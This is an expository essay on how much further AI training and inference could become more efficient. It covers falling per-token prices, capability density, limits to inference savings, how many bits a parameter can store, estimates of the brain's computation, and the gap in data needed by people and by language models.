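Finzi and colleagues tried to define how much a learner can extract from data when its computing time is limited. They start with the pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a random key into a long stream of bits. If a 256-bit key produces a billion bits, a learner with unlimited time could try every key, find the right one and predict the rest of the stream perfectly. They prove that nearly all of the billion bits look random to any learner with a realistic time limit. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, as most cryptographers believe.

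The irreducible loss depends on the computation available. Web pages contain passwords, encrypted messages and similar strings, which add to the loss of every practical learner even where a short program produced them. Under Solomonoff's bound, the strings produced by short programs would be easy to predict.

Finzi and colleagues separate the part of the data that can be learned from the part that looks random. Among all programs that model the data within a given time limit, they choose the one with the smallest sum of its own length and the number of bits still needed to encode the data using it. They call the program's length the "epiplexity" of the data, and the remaining bits the time-bounded entropy. A pseudorandom stream has almost no epiplexity, because no feasible program finds any structure in it.

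Epiplexity can be large even when the data come from a very short program. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone, by playing against itself. The rules and the training method fit into a short program, so by Solomonoff's measure there was hardly anything to learn. But working out good play from the rules takes enormous computation, and the trained network stores the results. For tasks like this, a learner needs almost no outside data and is limited by the computation needed to turn rules into skill.

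This theory does not yet provide a floor. Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some data grows with the logarithm of their size, but real data seem to contain far more structure than that. They estimate epiplexity by training neural networks and adding up how far the loss at each step lies above its final value. These estimates help predict which data will be most useful for training. But they describe what present networks extract, and a better learner might find a shorter program or more structure within the same time limit.

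## The cost of running a model of fixed capability

Learning theory gives no usable lower bound on the compute needed to train a model. The cost of running one is easier to study, because companies publish their prices and any model must at least store the information it uses. In a software-only feedback loop, the compute needed to run a model would determine how many AI researchers could run on a fixed stock of chips.

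### How fast prices have fallen

AI companies charge by the token. In a 2025 study, Epoch AI found the cheapest model that reached a given benchmark score at each date and fitted a trend to its price. Across six benchmarks and a range of scores, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The longest record is for GPT-3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Matching it cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021, $0.20 in December 2023 and $0.07 in October 2024. The price therefore fell about 17-fold a year until December 2023 and about 3.5-fold a year after that.

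Price per token can mislead, because reasoning models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplied each model's prices by the number of tokens it used to complete a whole benchmark, and found that the cost of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds a 13-fold fall a year across five benchmarks. In early 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

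Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reports a much slower fall of about 40% a year, and no fall between January and July 2026. The estimates differ mainly because Zhu tracks the list prices of all models on sale, adjusted for capability, while the other studies track only the cheapest models.

| Study | Period | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2021–2025 | Cheapest model at a given score, per token | 9–900×, median 50× |
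| Gundlach and colleagues | Apr 2024–Nov 2025 | Best-value models at a given score, per benchmark run | 5–10× |
| Roodman and Bye | 2023–2026 | Cheapest model at a given score, per question | 13× |
| Zhu | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | All models at a given capability, per token | 1.7× |

The cheapest model is the better guide to headroom, since a floor concerns the best software available. But a model that matches an older one on a single test may be worse at other tasks. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares Luna with GPT-5.5, a flagship model that OpenAI released eleven weeks earlier at five times the price. Luna did better on 9 of 23 benchmarks and worse on 14. On a test of recalling details from long inputs, Luna scored 41% and GPT-5.5 scored 82%.

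### How much of the fall is software

Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept smaller profits. Gundlach and colleagues separate these effects by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Several companies sell access to the same open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year among all the best-value models and 4.6-fold among the open ones. The gap was larger on problems from a mathematics competition, where the cost fell 11.7-fold and 4.7-fold. Shrinking profit margins may explain these gaps.

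Gundlach and colleagues then divide the figures for open models by 1.4 to allow for cheaper hardware. This leaves a software gain of about 3.2-fold a year, or half an order of magnitude, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for the science questions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates the hardware gain at 1.3-fold, which would raise the software gain to about 3.5-fold.

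The estimate depends on including only models that were good value when they appeared. Across all the open models in the sample, the cost of a given science score fell 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware improvements alone should have produced. As a commenter on Roodman and Bye's article notes, AI companies have made large losses, so investors may have subsidized part of the fall in proprietary models' prices.

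The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls more slowly as that level gets older. Roodman and Bye find that the cost drops 75-fold a year when a level is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competitors catch up. If so, most of the slowdown is weak evidence about the pace of research. Dividing the 4.7-fold drop by the hardware gain leaves about 3.5-fold a year, close to the software gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

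Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models on GPQA Diamond but only 1.7-fold for the lowest, and hardware could account for most of that 1.7-fold drop. The lowest-scoring models may already be close to the lowest practical cost, which would leave less to gain. Developers also have little reason to improve models that few customers want.

Some of the progress in benchmark scores came from spending more on each answer. The cost of achieving record performance rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the benchmark constant, scores on the science questions rose about half as fast. Mathematics and coding scores depended less on spending.

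### Capability per parameter

Another measure, capability density, does not involve prices. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well, divided by the number the model has. A model with 7 billion parameters that performs like a 14-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) recounts that the highest density among 29 open models doubled about every 3.3 months, or roughly 12-fold a year.

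A model's cost per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters it uses, so a 12-fold rise in density should cut costs by about as much. Gundlach and colleagues found a software gain of only about threefold. The two studies cover different years and models, and longer answers can raise the cost of a task without changing the model's size. Density could also look too high if developers trained small models on material that resembled the tests.

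*Densing Law of LLMs* predicts that the trend will last for "a considerable period" but does not calculate where it must end. Five more years of the trend would reduce the number of parameters needed to match a 100-billion-parameter model to about 340,000. By the measurements described below, a model that small could store roughly 85 to 150 kilobytes, which is less than the text of a short novel and too little to hold the original model's knowledge. The trend must therefore stop much sooner for at least some abilities.

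### The sources of savings and their limits

In an analysis of how long high running costs persist, Epoch AI lists many of the methods that make models cheaper to run, including smaller models, distillation and better use of memory. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much further each could cut costs, but simple arithmetic gives rough limits for several.

A smaller model trained on more text can match a larger one, which makes it cheaper to run but more expensive to train. The investment firm a16z named this in 2024 as a major reason for falling prices. According to the re-analysed fit of the scaling formula, a model a third the size of Chinchilla could match it after training on 9.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, using 2.3 times the training computation. A model a fifth the size would need 139 trillion tokens and 20 times the computation. Below 10.7 billion parameters,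 6.5 times smaller than Chinchilla, no amount of text would be enough, because the loss from limited size alone would be too great. Developers have already made much of the possible reduction in size. A model with 14 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens could shrink by only another factor of 1.9. Better designs or better data would change these limits.

Distillation is one way to provide better data, because a small model can learn much more from a large model's worked solutions than from ordinary text. The small model still cannot store more than its parameters have room for. No one knows how small a model could be and still learn a given set of skills.

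Lowering numerical precision can save only a limited amount, because each parameter needs at least one bit. Developers usually train models with 16 bits per parameter and often run them with 8 or 4. Using fewer bits does not reduce the number of operations, but each one needs less energy and chip area, and the chip moves less data. Going from 8 bits to 1 would save at most a factor of eight. The useful limit is probably above one bit, because experiments show that a parameter can hold between 2 and 4 bits of knowledge. A one-bit model would therefore need at least two to four times as many parameters to know as much. For a knowledgeable model, the largest possible saving may be fourfold, from going from 8 bits to 2.

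Some mixture-of-experts models leave most of their parameters unused on each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. Gundlach and colleagues find that such models often give the best value at moderate and high prices, while ordinary models are still cheapest for easy tasks. They suggest that an expert must have a minimum size to be useful. Sending tokens to the right experts also takes time, which matters more in a small model. No theory gives the minimum number of parameters needed for each token, so it is unknown how much further that number can fall.

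Most models write one token at a time, and for each one the chip has to read all the parameters in use from memory. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together, keeping those before the first mistake. If the large model accepts each drafted token with 80% probability, a four-token draft gives an average of 3.4 tokens per check, including one that the large model supplies itself. An endless draft would give five, so longer drafts can raise the average by at most a factor of 1.5. A better drafting model would raise that limit, but some tokens are impossible to guess. The method saves time but not arithmetic, because the large model still processes every token.

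Caching avoids repeating work. To write a new token, a Transformer needs intermediate results for all the earlier ones. If it stores them, writing 10,000 tokens means processing 10,000 tokens instead of about 50 million. This is already standard practice, so it offers no further savings. Providers also store the results for prompts that they receive repeatedly, and charge about a tenth of the normal price for those tokens. If repeated prompts would otherwise make up 60% of a customer's bill, this discount cuts the bill by a factor of 2.2. Making those tokens free would only raise that factor to 2.5.

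Peak chip speed limits the gains from better use of hardware, as it does in training, so a program running at 40% of the peak can get at most 2.5 times faster this way. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Capacity to run agents therefore grew about 1.8-fold for the same nominal computing power, though some of that gain may come from chips with faster memory. Two such gains would multiply to about 3.2-fold, which is more than a program at 40% of the peak could achieve through better use of hardware.

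Models can also solve problems with less written reasoning. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer, removing the reasoning would cut its output by a factor of about 100. But many problems need a long series of steps, so the real saving must be smaller.

| Source of savings | What stops it | Room left in these examples |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models trained longer | Loss from limited size | 1.9× |
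| Lower precision | Bits needed to hold the model's knowledge | 4× |
| Drafting several tokens at once | Tokens that cannot be guessed | 1.5× |
| Caching repeated prompts | The part of the bill that is not repeated | 1.1× |
| Better use of hardware | Peak speed of the chip | 2.5× |
| Distillation | Storage in the small model | Unknown |
| Using fewer parameters per token | Minimum useful size of an expert | Unknown |
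| Shorter reasoning | Steps the problem requires | Unknown, below 100× |

The five savings with calculable limits multiply to about 30-fold, or 1.5 orders of magnitude. The true total is probably lower, because drafting several tokens and using the hardware better both exploit the same idle capacity. If all software progress came from these five, a threefold gain each year would exhaust them in about three years. Progress beyond that would have to come from the last three rows, or from designs and data that let a small model do more.

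### How much a parameter can store

Skills such as arithmetic may fit into very few parameters because a short procedure covers endless cases, but arbitrary facts don't compress this way. Nobody can infer a museum's opening year from its name. If any of 500 years is plausible, the answer contains about 9 bits of information (log₂ 500), and a model that knows it must store those bits. The storage floor is the smallest model whose parameters can hold all the facts it must know.

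Researchers measure how much a model can store by training it on randomly generated data, because they know exactly how much information the data contain and can calculate how much of it the model has memorised. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li did this with invented facts and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. John Morris and colleagues, who separated memorisation from general learning, found about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models.

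Suppose a model has to store a billion facts, each with a million equally likely answers, such as the names of places. Each fact takes about 20 bits, so all of them take about 20 billion bits, or 2.5 gigabytes. A model that stores 2 bits per parameter would need at least 10 billion parameters to hold them, and one that stores 3.6 bits per parameter would need at least 5.6 billion. Neither figure includes the parameters needed for grammar and reasoning.

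At 8 bits per parameter, the 10-billion-parameter model takes up 10 gigabytes, four times the size of the facts it stores. Even perfect storage of these facts could therefore save only another 0.6 OOM of memory. This is the same fourfold saving as in the precision example, so a developer could not get it twice.

Real facts are harder to store than this example suggests. Lu and colleagues estimated that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of more than a billion statements, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. At 2 bits each, a trillion parameters could in principle hold 250 gigabytes. Models apparently use their capacity much less efficiently when they have seen each fact only a limited number of times, so better training could still make them smaller.

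In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li tested whether newer models store facts more efficiently, using 1,400 questions that range from well-known facts to the work of little-known computer scientists. Among 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If factual knowledge had followed the densing law, accuracy would have risen ten times as fast.

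The result rules out a 12-fold yearly gain in facts per parameter, but not a modest one. The upper end of Li's 95% interval, 0.33 points a month, would mean that a given set of facts fits in a model 1.8 times smaller each year. Refusals could also hide some progress, because Li counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer and observes that some later models refuse more often. Still, the large contrast with reasoning benchmarks suggests that much of the measured gain in density comes from skills rather than knowledge.

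The facts a model knows set a minimum on how much memory it needs, but they hardly limit how few operations it could use. Li found that the accuracy of mixture-of-experts models depends more on their total number of parameters than on the number used per token. A model could hold a trillion parameters and use a small fraction of them to answer any one question.

### Looking facts up

A model can also look up facts in a separate database or on the web. Li cites Mallen and colleagues, who found that lookup succeeds on obscure facts that models fail to recall. Disk storage is much cheaper than the fast memory of an AI chip, so moving facts to disk lowers the cost even though the total amount of information stays the same.

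Lookup can remove only the parameters that store facts. If these are 90% of the model, the smallest possible model becomes ten times smaller, but if they are half, it shrinks only by half. The true share is uncertain. A model also needs some knowledge to decide what to look up. It can easily look up a museum's opening year, but scientific work often requires noticing that a result from one field solves a problem in another. A model that had never stored the result might not search for it.

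Lookup also takes computation. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters and a database replaces the 10-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, and that each lookup adds 500 tokens to its input. Processing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter. For a short question and answer of 50 tokens, the large model uses about 10¹² FLOP and the small one slightly more, so lookup saves memory but no computation. For a task with 5,000 tokens of reasoning and one lookup, the small model uses about a ninth as much computation as the large one, assuming it can do the reasoning. Luna's low score on recalling details from long inputs suggests that cheaper models may also make poorer use of the text they retrieve, at least when there is a lot of it.

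### The argument from small brains

Animals provide some evidence about how small a capable system could be. In *Headroom for AI development*, the machine-learning researcher John Langford points to *Portia*, a jumping spider whose brain is a million times smaller than a human's. The spider can plan a route to its prey and follow it for up to an hour. Langford estimates that 100 million numbers could represent the connections in its brain, and that a processor doing a billion operations a second could run them in real time. He was unsure whether any existing model, however large, could do what the spider does.

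If these estimates are right, a network slightly smaller than the smallest GPT-2 would be enough for this kind of planning and movement. But the spider needs almost no factual knowledge. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, 100 million parameters could store 10 to 18 million of the 20-bit facts in the example above, or less than 2% of the billion. A model of that size could act as a knowledgeable assistant only if it looked nearly everything up, and the spider's behaviour doesn't show that such a small brain could reason about what it found.

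Langford's example for language is Alex, a grey parrot that learned a modest vocabulary and used it meaningfully. Alex's brain weighed about a hundredth as much as a human's, and Langford estimates it had a billion neurons and did about 10¹² operations a second. Langford concedes that Alex's language was too limited to prove that language models could be much smaller, but finds it plausible that most of Alex's brain was doing things other than language.

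On these figures, current software already compares well with the parrot. The same 10¹² operations a second could run Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024 that scores 71% on MMLU, at about 60 tokens a second. Even if only a hundredth of Alex's brain handled language, that share of the computation could run the smallest GPT-2, which has a far larger vocabulary than Alex had, at about 40 tokens a second. The tasks are not the same, because Alex connected words to real objects and GPT-2 cannot. But the comparison still gives no reason to expect large reductions in the computation needed for language.

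Langford's argument is stronger for long-term memory. A squirrel can return to its buried nuts after months, during which it has seen the equivalent of billions of tokens. A Transformer that kept all those tokens in its cache would need an enormous memory. But if the squirrel remembers 3,000 hiding places (an invented number) at 30 bits each, the locations take up only 11 kilobytes. Recognising the places and finding its way back takes more memory, but the squirrel clearly does not have to store everything it saw. Models that kept similarly brief records of long inputs could save several orders of magnitude of memory on tasks like this, provided they could tell in advance which details would matter.

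## The human brain as a yardstick for training

People learn to do research within about thirty years, using a brain that runs on 20 watts. If we knew how much computation this learning takes, we would know that the minimum for training a system with human abilities is no higher, because people already learn with that amount. A human brain is better evidence here than a spider's or a parrot's because it supports the abilities that AI systems would need to do AI research.

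The usual estimate for a human lifetime of learning is 10²⁴ FLOP, based on about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain over about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years. One H100 chip can also do roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so one chip would need 32 years to do this much computation, and 10,000 chips would need 28 hours. The main uncertainty is the brain's rate of computation, which is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Stopping at age 18 and leaving out sleep would lower the total by only a factor of 2.6.

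### How much computation a brain does

The figure of 10¹⁵ comes from *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods.

Carlsmith relies most on counting signals between brain cells. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, which send one another electrical pulses, or spikes, across 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses. If each neuron spikes between once every ten seconds and once a second, the synapses together carry 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second. A simple model of how one spike affects the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated. The total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The same range covers 100 to a million FLOP per second per neuron for determining when each neuron fires.

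This budget also has to cover learning. Carlsmith thinks it plausibly does, partly because many of the changes involved happen slowly. The brain also signals in other ways, such as through slower chemical messages and cells other than neurons. Carlsmith guesses these add little, because they are slower, less precise or less common than spikes.

Another approach is to find an AI system that does the same job as part of the brain, and scale up its computation to the whole brain. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. In the middle case, Carlsmith assumes that people use 1% of the visual cortex for this task, which is 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's neurons, and that a network as good as a person would need 100 times as much computation. These two assumptions,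 which Carlsmith describes as "very made-up", give an estimate of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for the whole brain.

The other two methods give even looser estimates. One is based on the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, which limits an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts to about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP per second. The brain could exceed this limit if its operations erase fewer bits than a computer doing the same work. The other method estimates the brain's capacity by comparing how fast it moves information with how fast computers do.

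| Method | FLOP per second | Total over 10⁹ seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Counting signals between neurons | 10¹³–10¹⁷ | 10²²–10²⁶ |
| Scaling up from image recognition | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ | 10²²–3 × 10²⁶ |
| Scaling up from the retina | 10¹²–10²⁰ | 10²¹–10²⁹ |
| Comparing communication speeds | about 10¹⁴–3 × 10¹⁷ | 10²³–3 × 10²⁶ |
| Energy limit | at most 10¹⁹–7 × 10²¹ | at most 10²⁸–7 × 10³⁰ |

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is necessary at under 10%. Estimating the brain's computation shows how much is sufficient for its abilities, but a better design might need far less.

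Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to run a system that can do what a brain does, and warned that creating such a system is a substantial further challenge. Getting from this rate to the 10²⁴ figure for training requires assuming a program that starts out as well prepared to learn as a newborn child, which nobody has written.

### Training runs compared with a lifetime

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) compared this lifetime figure with the training compute of GPT-6, then a future model. It estimated that compute at 10²⁹ FLOP, assuming the same growth from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Training GPT-6 would then use five OOMs more computation than a person does in a lifetime, which Forethought treated as a rough minimum for how much more efficient training could become.

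Recent training runs have been much smaller. In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used under 10²⁶ operations, which puts them less than two OOMs above the human lifetime. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum discussion of the announcement, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models may be exceptions. Nesov uses a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, and guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷ for its successor, which would make the gaps 2.5 and 3.2 OOMs.

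The uncertainty about the brain is larger than any of these differences:

| Brain, FLOP per second | Lifetime total | A 10²⁶ FLOP training run uses | A 10²⁹ FLOP training run uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 4 OOMs more | 7 OOMs more |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 2 OOMs more | 5 OOMs more |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | the same | 3 OOMs more |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 4 OOMs less | 1 OOM less |

If the brain needs 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, training most recent Claude models took no more computation than a person uses, and the brain is no evidence that training could take less.

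Even a precise ratio would measure headroom only if the model and the person ended up with the same abilities. Training Chinchilla, a 2022 model, took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than the central estimate for a human lifetime, but Chinchilla could do very little of what an educated adult can do. Later models have got far more out of the same computation, so there can be a great deal of headroom even when the ratio is small.

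The ratio can also make software look worse than it is, because it compares a model with a single human lifetime of learning, and today's models know more facts and languages than any one person. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could do the work of specialists in 100 different fields. Those 100 people used 10²⁴ FLOP each, or 10²⁶ in total, so counting all their lifetimes removes the gap. But that count is too generous to the model, because each person learned separately to see, walk and talk, and a single learner would have to do so only once. The fair figure in this example is between zero and two OOMs.

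Whether Anthropic's disclosure lowers Forethought's estimate depends on what the smaller runs achieve. If models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can already do what Forethought expected from 10²⁹, either better software has already delivered three of the five OOMs or the original estimate was too high. If they can't, a system that could fully automate AI research might still take 10²⁹ FLOP to train with present methods, and the gap for that system would still be five OOMs.

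### The gap in data

People also learn from much less text than language models do. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that a person hears or reads an average of 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly five to six OOMs more. Langford, in *Headroom for AI development*, estimates that a person takes in one token a second, or a billion by age 31, which is four OOMs fewer than GPT-4 is thought to have used.

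The LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that most of this gap comes from unfair comparisons. It assumes that a 12-year-old has encountered 100 million words and puts the gap at roughly four orders of magnitude, but the 15 to 40 trillion tokens it lists for recent open models would make it more than five.

Similar gaps exist outside language. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that even if all 16 years of earlier experience count as training, this is 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed. A person can become competitive at the strategy game StarCraft II in well under a year, whereas DeepMind's AlphaStar learned from about 18 years of human games and then about 13,300 years of games against itself.

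These comparisons have drawn three main objections. Evolution may have done much of the training in advance, the senses supply far more data than words do, and people choose what to learn.

### Evolution as earlier training

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, while a language model starts from random numbers. If evolution counts as training, a human lifetime is the last and shortest stage of the brain's training.

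Patel and Langford both answer that the genome is too small to hold the results of such training. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each carrying two bits because it can be any of four letters. That makes less than 0.8 gigabytes (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes is too high), whereas frontier models take up terabytes. Only part of the genome concerns the brain. Langford allows a billion base pairs for that part, or 2 billion bits, which is still about two orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model.

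Langford's estimate for language is far smaller. Humans and chimpanzees separated roughly 10 million years ago and differ by about 35 million base pairs. About half of those changes happened on the human side. If language developed during the last million years, and genes changed at a steady rate, about a tenth of the human changes date from that period. That is 1.75 million base pairs, or 3.5 million bits, which is less than half a megabyte.

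The genome therefore cannot contain a pretrained network or a large store of facts. It could still contain an excellent learning method, since a method can be short but very hard to find. Patel thinks evolution found good settings for the brain's learning process and good objectives for it to pursue. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has argued that the objectives matter more. On this view, inherited drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity direct a child towards the experiences that teach the most.

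AI research offers some support for this idea. Many early game-playing agents failed at games in which rewards are rare, because random play almost never reached one. Agent57, which also received rewards for discovering new situations, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a widely used Atari collection. Such a curiosity reward takes only a few lines of code, so even a small genome could encode one. According to the LessWrong post, Byrnes nevertheless doubts that reward functions explain much of the gap and thinks the brain uses a learning method nobody has yet discovered.

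If evolution did find a better learning method, its search corresponds to research, not training. Measurements of AI efficiency, such as the AlexNet record, also separate the two. Once researchers have found a method, every new system can use it, just as every newborn does. So even with the evolution objection, the minimum compute needed for training is still at or below 10²⁴ FLOP, if Carlsmith's central estimate is right. The objection does affect how much research is likely to be needed to reach that minimum. A method that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to find could also take researchers a very large effort, and returns to research would then be low even if training could still become much more efficient.

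Patel also gives an answer that doesn't depend on the genome. Even after pretraining, a model seems to need large amounts of data for each new skill. Companies hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, whereas an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt a task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would practise a textbook problem once or twice.

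The LessWrong post gives evidence on the other side. A pretrained model can often pick up a new notation from a single example in its prompt, or use unfamiliar software after reading the instructions once. Both observations can be true, because what a model learns from a prompt does not change its parameters and is gone in the next conversation. People are better at learning something quickly and then retaining it. Patel's evidence for the size of this difference is largely what data companies advertise for and earn, so it can't be used to estimate the difference in OOMs.

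Some of a person's learning speed also comes from earlier experience. In a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, which the LessWrong post describes, people played either a simple video game or a version with its objects disguised, so that ladders and enemies were no longer recognizable. Players of the original finished in under 2 minutes, while players of the disguised version took more than 20 minutes. This is a good reason not to compare 20 hours of driving lessons with the whole training of a self-driving car. It doesn't affect the comparison of lifetime totals, which already include childhood.

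### What the senses add

A child also sees, hears and touches things, and by most estimates this extra data shrinks the gap considerably. The most detailed calculation is in the LessWrong post. Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, at about 10 bits per second per fibre. Because the two eyes see nearly the same scene, the calculation counts them as 1.2 eyes, which gives 12 million bits per second. Over 200 million waking seconds, a 12-year-old receives about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. A collection of 40 trillion tokens contains only about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, at four bits per token.

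| What the estimate counts | Person | Model | Model's data compared with the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words by adulthood (Patel) | 2 × 10⁸ tokens | 10¹³ to over 10¹⁴ tokens | 5–6 OOMs more |
| Words by age 31 (Langford) | 10⁹ tokens | 10¹³ tokens | 4 OOMs more |
| All senses by adulthood (Patel) | tens to hundreds of billions of tokens | tens to hundreds of trillions | about 3 OOMs more |
| All senses by age 31 (Langford) | 10¹² tokens | 10¹³ tokens | 1 OOM more |
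| Sight by age 12, in bits (LessWrong post) | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | 1 OOM less |

Langford bases his figure for the senses on the saying that a picture is worth a thousand words, which he notes is fairly close to how developers feed images into Transformers. He also cites a research estimate that people consciously process only about 10 bits per second. By that measure, the senses would add almost nothing to the words.

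The best reply to these figures is that people who cannot see or hear are just as intelligent, despite receiving far less data. In a comment on the post, Byrnes recalls that sight supplies more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, and sight and hearing together more than 99.5%, though he adds that the calculation is controversial. By those figures, a child born deaf and blind would receive less than 0.5% of the usual amount. If we treat the post's estimate for sight as roughly the total, 0.5% is about 1.2 × 10¹³ bits by the age of 12, or about a thirteenth of the text collection.

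Sensory data therefore cannot be the main source of human intelligence, even if it helps a sighted child learn faster. The size of the remaining gap is uncertain. It is thirteenfold, or only about one OOM, if every bit of touch and movement data is as informative as text. Much of that data must be repetitive, so the gap in useful information is probably wider. Byrnes adds that a fair comparison with sighted people should also count the images and video in a model's training data.

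### Choosing what to learn next

People can look for the information they lack. A child who doesn't understand a word can ask about it, while a language model in pretraining gets whatever text comes next, including a lot it can already predict. A commenter on the LessWrong post thinks this difference is important and expects models to become more efficient as they train more on their own attempts and mistakes.

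A learner that chooses its own examples can in principle learn from far less data. Suppose a machine accepts every number above some threshold between one and a million, and a learner has to find the threshold. If the learner sees the results for random numbers, it needs on the order of a million examples to find the threshold exactly. If it can choose the numbers, it can try 500,000 first, then the middle of whichever half remains, and so on, finding the threshold after 20 tries. This saves nearly five OOMs of data, about as much as the whole gap in words.

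Learners that choose their own examples can also save computation. In the noisy parity problem, a learner that sees only random settings of the 1,000 switches must search through trillions of combinations to find the 10 that matter. A learner that can set the switches itself needs only to flip one at a time and see whether the displayed word changes. Because the machine makes errors, the learner repeats each test 15 times and takes the majority result. This requires 30,000 readings and identifies the right switches with a probability of about 98%. The method uses many more examples than the minimum of about 110, but very little computation.

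It is unclear how much of human efficiency comes from this kind of choice. According to the LessWrong post, a carefully ordered curriculum probably doesn't matter much. Children learn most things without one, and curricula brought little improvement in the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. But a fixed curriculum doesn't let the learner choose what to learn from. Langford notes that researchers have hardly explored interactive data collection, while better selection of fixed text has not closed the gap. Microsoft tried such selection with its Phi models, but the latest version still needed 10 trillion tokens.

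If choice does explain much of the gap, AI developers could adopt it too, so it doesn't reduce the room for improvement. It would work best where a model can run experiments quickly, as in programming. A model that has to question people or control a robot would learn only as fast as the people answer or the robot moves.

### Whether saving data also saves computation

A learner that needs less data needs less computation only if it does not use more computation on each example. The LessWrong post argues that most known ways of closing the gap do use more computation per example.

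One of these is size. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, while one of the largest AI models, Claude Mythos, has a rumoured 10 trillion parameters. If a synapse is worth one parameter, the brain is 15 times larger. Larger models learn more from the same text. The computer in a Tesla has room for only about 32 billion parameters, which may be partly why self-driving software needs so many miles of data. Patel replies that size cannot account for most of the gap. According to the scaling formula for today's models, even an infinitely large one would need only about ten times less data, or one OOM. That leaves three to five OOMs of the difference in words unexplained, unless the formula fails for models as large as the brain.

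Another way is to practise in imagination. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system, learns to predict what will happen in a game and uses the predictions to plan its moves. After the equivalent of two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it scored better than people on 15 of them, but it did badly on several that require long exploration. Byrnes objects to counting only the real games in such comparisons. If AlphaZero had needed just 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the other 40 million, he would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how it learns. Imagined games take computation, and a person rehearsing something mentally is mostly not taking in anything new.

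Developers can also get more out of a fixed collection of text. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents related to those it already had, then added them to the training data. This achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought, though generating the extra documents took more computation. Some methods save both data and computation. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on 160 million tokens of patterns produced by simple artificial rules. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, a gain that closes only a small part of the gap with the brain.

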